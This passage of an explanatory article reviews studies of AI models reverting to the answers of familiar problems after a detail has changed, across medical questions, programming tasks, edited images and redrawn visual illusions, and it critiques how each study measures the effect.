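Whether the instruction is worth using depends on what share of the questions are modified. The instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 4.4 points on the original questions and raised it by 6.6 points on the modified ones. It therefore raises the model's overall accuracy only if more than 4.4 / (4.4 + 6.6), or 40%, of the questions are modified. The last column of the table gives this break-even share for seven models.

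| Model | Originals: without / with instruction | Modified: without / with instruction | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% / 44.4% | 20.9% / 31.9% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning off | 73.7% / 61.8% | 21.4% / 27.5% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% / 68.5% | 21.3% / 27.9% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 77.3% / 72.4% | 26.8% / 35.4% | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% / 79.0% | 26.6% / 37.2% | 15% |
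| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% / 86.1% | 22.7% / 26.3% | 9% |
| o1 | 86.1% / 86.2% | 29.9% / 41.0% | 0% |

The lowest shares are uncertain because a change of a point or two on 158 problems may be due to chance. Results on the image problems were more erratic. The average score on the originals did not change, but GPT-4.5 fell from 91% to 77% while SenseChat-Vision rose from 57% to 73%.

Most people who ask a chatbot about a famous puzzle probably want the answer to the original version, so a break-even share of 40% is high. Restricting the instruction to classic puzzles, as Anthropic did, would protect questions about other subjects. It would not remove the loss shown in the table, because most of Yan and colleagues' original problems were classic puzzles.

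## The same failure in medicine, code and images

A changed detail matters more in a patient's case or a programming task than in a riddle, because someone may act on the answer. Researchers have tested for answer collapse in medicine, programming and questions about images. Some of these tests can show that a model reverted to the original answer, but others can show only that it became less accurate.

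### Medical exam questions

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

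| Model | Original: correct of 68 | Modified: correct of 68 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 (8.8 points) |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 (16.2 points) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 58 to 63 | 33 to 42 | 18 to 25 (26.5 to 36.8 points) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 26 (38.2 points) |

Three models are in one row because the article's text and table differ on which model lost 18 questions, which lost 23 and which lost 25.

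*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one question about a newborn whose foot turns inward, a condition that usually resolves without treatment. The correct option in the original question was "Reassurance", which is missing from the modified version.

This design cannot record answer collapse, because the original answer is no longer an option. The patient's condition is also unchanged, so reassurance is still correct. Remembering the original answer could help, since a model that recalls "Reassurance" can identify it as missing and choose "None of the other answers". If the new option kept the old one's letter, a model that had memorised only the letter would also answer correctly.

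Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But the modified version requires more of a model, which has to reject every treatment on the list, including any that are reasonable but second best. In the original, it can pick the best option without being sure that the others are wrong. The model may also have learned that "none of the above" is rarely the right answer in an exam.

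Replacing a *wrong* option with the same phrase would help to separate these explanations. If accuracy fell there too, the phrase itself would be part of the cause. The study has no such control, so it shows that accuracy fell but not that memory caused the fall. The loss still matters in practice, because a doctor who gives a model a list of possible treatments may have left out the right one.

### Medical ethics cases

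The altered ethics cases from Soffer and colleagues are a better test, because a model can still give the original answer. Besides the surgeon riddle, the researchers used a well-known dilemma in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. In the modified version, the parents have already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal, according to Mount Sinai.

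This looks like answer collapse. The recommendation only makes sense if the parents have refused, but the text states that they have not. The case's difficulty probably doesn't explain the error, because the edit removes the conflict that made it hard.

The child would receive the transfusion under either answer, so this mistake would probably lead to a needless dispute with the parents. In another case, a doctor might rely on the model to notice the one fact that makes a patient unusual. The hospital's account gives no counts for individual models, so it shows that the mistake occurs in medical cases but not how often.

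### Programs that solve the old task

Researchers can check code for reversion by running it. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and made up to ten successive edits to each. They then ran the models' programs on the tests for the *original* problem, because a program that passes these tests still does the original task.

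They made three kinds of edit:

- *Deletion* removes another tenth of the text at each step.
- *Jargon* replaces an ordinary word with an obscure technical one.
- *A flip* changes a word that determines the task, such as "max" to "min".

Each problem also includes the name of the function the model has to write, and this name often describes the task. The researchers tried every edit both with this name visible and with a neutral word in its place.

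| Edit | Passed original tests, name visible | Passed original tests, name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Flip | 46% | 34% |

Only the flips are a clear test of answer collapse. After a deletion, the text does not describe a different task, so guessing the original task is often reasonable. The jargon edits are ambiguous. In one problem, a program has to count the segments in a line of text, defined as unbroken runs of "non-space characters". The edits changed "characters" to terms such as "phonemes" and "morphemes", and all six models still split the text at the spaces, but there was no obvious alternative.

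If a program written for a flip passes the original tests, that is stronger evidence of answer collapse than a matching number in a mathematics problem, because a program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by accident. But this holds only if the edited task requires different results. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flips and was told to change each problem so that a correct solution would fail the original tests. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited problems may still have been compatible with those tests, so a program that passed them could have been correct.

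The visible function name can also contradict the task. For example, a task might now ask for the smallest total while the function is still called "max_total", and a programmer might reasonably ask which to follow. The 34% figure is therefore the fairer estimate, although other traces of the original problem remained in the prompt.

Some of the other 54% of programs in the version with visible names may not reflect the flip either, because a program with an unrelated bug also fails the original tests. Models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits. Excluding those problems, roughly half of the remaining programs still did the original task. The figures for flipped problems are averages over up to ten successive flips. By the tenth, fewer than 30% of programs passed for most of the models without extended reasoning, so the rate after a single flip was presumably higher than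 the average.

Extended reasoning did not help. With the name hidden, the reasoning versions passed the original tests 1.6 percentage points more often after a flip, which could be due to chance, and 4 points more often after a jargon edit. Their explanations changed as more jargon was added, but more than half of the substantially changed explanations still came with a program that did the original task.

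### When a picture changes

A *vision-language model* answers questions about pictures as well as text. A component called a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that the rest of the model processes with the question. A small change to the picture may be lost in this encoding, whereas an edited word in a riddle or programming task always reaches the model. A vision-language model that gives the original answer may therefore have failed to use the change or never received it.

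Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, edited pictures of familiar things and asked five models to count one kind of part in each. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, correctly answered every question about a sample of unedited pictures. The table gives their average accuracy on the edited ones.

| Subject | Edit | Correct |
|---|---|---|
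| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |

Across these subjects and a set of optical illusions, 75.70% of answers matched the familiar answer that the researchers had specified in advance, a share they call the *bias rate*. It counts these answers rather than all errors, so it measures how often models revert to the original answer.

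Some of the matches may be accidental, because a model that overlooks the extra leg will also give the usual number. Memory is also not the only possible cause. The grids were new designs that no model could have memorised, yet 43.45% of the answers matched the pattern in the surrounding cells.

Two other results suggest that familiarity matters. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" on a logo with four stripes, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points. When the background was removed, the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12% and accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. Removing the background takes away clues to what the object is, though it may also make counting easier. Hiding the function name in code and giving Malek and colleagues' trivial puzzles an unfamiliar setting had similar effects.

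Vo and colleagues also tested whether the extra leg was lost in the encoding. They trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, and it recovered the information needed to count the legs with 95.26% accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can receive the change and still fail to use it. The test requires access to a model's internal activity, so it cannot have covered the five commercial models.

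Instructions to double-check the answer or rely only on the picture helped very little. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but accuracy fell again as the responses grew even longer. The bias rate kept falling, so the longest responses were replacing the familiar answer with other wrong answers.

*Seeing What Is Actually There*, from July 2026, reports similar results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. The table divides their answers about edited pictures into correct answers, familiar but wrong answers, and other errors.

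| Subject | GPT-5: correct / familiar / other | Claude Sonnet 4: correct / familiar / other |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 15.1% / 84.5% / 0.4% | 19.5% / 73.7% / 6.8% |
| Medical images | 31.5% / 66.3% / 2.3% | 41.5% / 56.8% / 1.7% |
| Industrial images | 85.1% / 14.5% / 0.4% | 67.3% / 32.3% / 0.4% |

The same model can evidently respond to an edit in one field and miss one in another. The medical result is worrying but harder to interpret than the counting result. *Seeing What Is Actually There* reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 93.2% of the counting questions about unedited pictures, but only 60.8% of the medical ones. Some of its errors on the edited medical images may therefore reflect a general difficulty with medical images.

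### The repeat ratio in VFaith

*VFaith* (Yu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used an image-editing model to alter the images in more than 600 visual reasoning questions, changing the detail that determined each answer. In one example, a label on a diagram changed from "Earthquakes within the crust" to "Earthquakes within the lithosphere". People checked that the original answer was now wrong and that another listed option was right.

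To measure reversion, the researchers calculated a *repeat ratio*:

Repeat ratio = *N*(*a*_orig = *g*_orig and *a*_edit = *g*_orig) / *N*(*a*_orig = *g*_orig and *a*_edit ≠ *g*_edit)

*N* is the number of questions that meet the conditions in brackets, *a* is the model's answer and *g* is the correct one, before or after the edit. The denominator is the number of questions that the model got right with the original picture and wrong with the edited one. The numerator is the number of those errors that repeated the original answer. If a model solves 100 originals, gets ten of the edited versions wrong and gives the original answer to eight of those ten, its repeat ratio is 80%.

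| Model | Original pictures | Edited pictures | Repeat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.01% | 82.81% | 86.36% |
| GPT-4o | 81.48% | 75.60% | 86.96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.60% | 72.89% | 72.92% |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.31% | 60.39% | 80.52% |

These ratios are far above the one third that random guessing would produce with four options. Commercial models have higher ratios, and from this Yu and colleagues conclude that they rely more on memorised knowledge. But the ratio is a share of errors, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 17% of the edited questions wrong, so it reverted on at most 15% of them. InternVL3-78B, an open model with a lower ratio, reverted on between 14% and 32% of the edited questions.

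A model can also have a high repeat ratio without answering from memory. If it misses the edit, the two pictures look the same to it, and it should give the same answer to both even if it has never encountered either before. To check for this, the researchers wrote 91 questions about the edited details. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 41.76% correctly and GPT-4o 36.26%, which suggests that the models often missed the edits.

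That test may exaggerate the problem, since Gemini did about twice as well on the reasoning questions that depended on such details. The answer options mixed descriptions of the picture before and after the edit, which may have made the questions unusually hard. Still, the type of edit seems to matter. Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude all did slightly better after the edit on questions about text in a picture, but their scores fell by 10 to 13 percentage points on questions about everyday scenes. Changed text may be easier to detect than a changed object.

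### Illusions that are not there

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, redrew ten famous illusions to remove the illusion. In the new Müller-Lyer picture, one line really is much longer. A picture based on the ambiguous duck-rabbit drawing shows an ordinary duck.

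The versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini available in December 2024 treated most of the redrawn pictures as illusions. A reply that the two Müller-Lyer lines are equal is a clear reversion, because it is correct for the original picture and plainly wrong for the new one. The three models did even worse when the prompt called the picture a visual illusion, but that description was false and might mislead a person too.

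The models also reported illusions in some of the simple control pictures, which Ullman had not designed to resemble any illusion. Memory of a particular picture cannot easily explain those replies. They look more like a general tendency to answer as if there were a trick, which Fascendini and colleagues also found when they adapted Ullman's idea to riddles.

A later study, *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), used controls to test whether models fail because they recognize an illusion or because they have difficulty seeing the change. Sun, Li and colleagues edited 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer reversed. They also made a matching pair of pictures without the features that cause the illusion. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, this would mean two plain lines, equal in one picture and unequal in the other. A model had to answer both a question and its opposite correctly, such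 as whether the lines are the same and whether they are different.

| Model | Illusion: original / edited | Control: original / edited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% / 4.45% | 96.55% / 52.24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% / 20.90% | 92.07% / 50.17% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% / 27.55% | 88.97% / 49.17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% / 50.66% | 83.79% / 61.55% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.45% / 32.72% | 93.79% / 28.79% |

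The controls are essential because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so every error on an edited picture matches the original answer. GPT-5 lost 87 percentage points on the illusions and 44 on the controls. The loss on the controls shows that it had trouble with the changes even without an illusion, but the extra loss on the illusions is good evidence that the familiar picture interfered. GPT-5's score of 4.45% is also much lower than the 25% expected from guessing each answer at random.

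Qwen3-VL-8B, by contrast, did slightly worse on the edited controls than on the edited illusions, so a failure to detect the change is enough to explain its errors. A model can therefore give the original answer either because the familiar picture misleads it or because it cannot tell the edited picture from the original. More training on modified pictures might help in the first case, while the second may require a better vision encoder.

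Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On illusions about size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 percentage points on the edited pictures and fell by 84 points on the originals. The researchers take the gain as a sign that GPT-5 could already see the differences without the instruction. But a model that always answered "different" would show the same pattern, because it would be right whenever the shapes differ and wrong whenever they match. The instruction may have mainly switched GPT-5 from one fixed answer to another.
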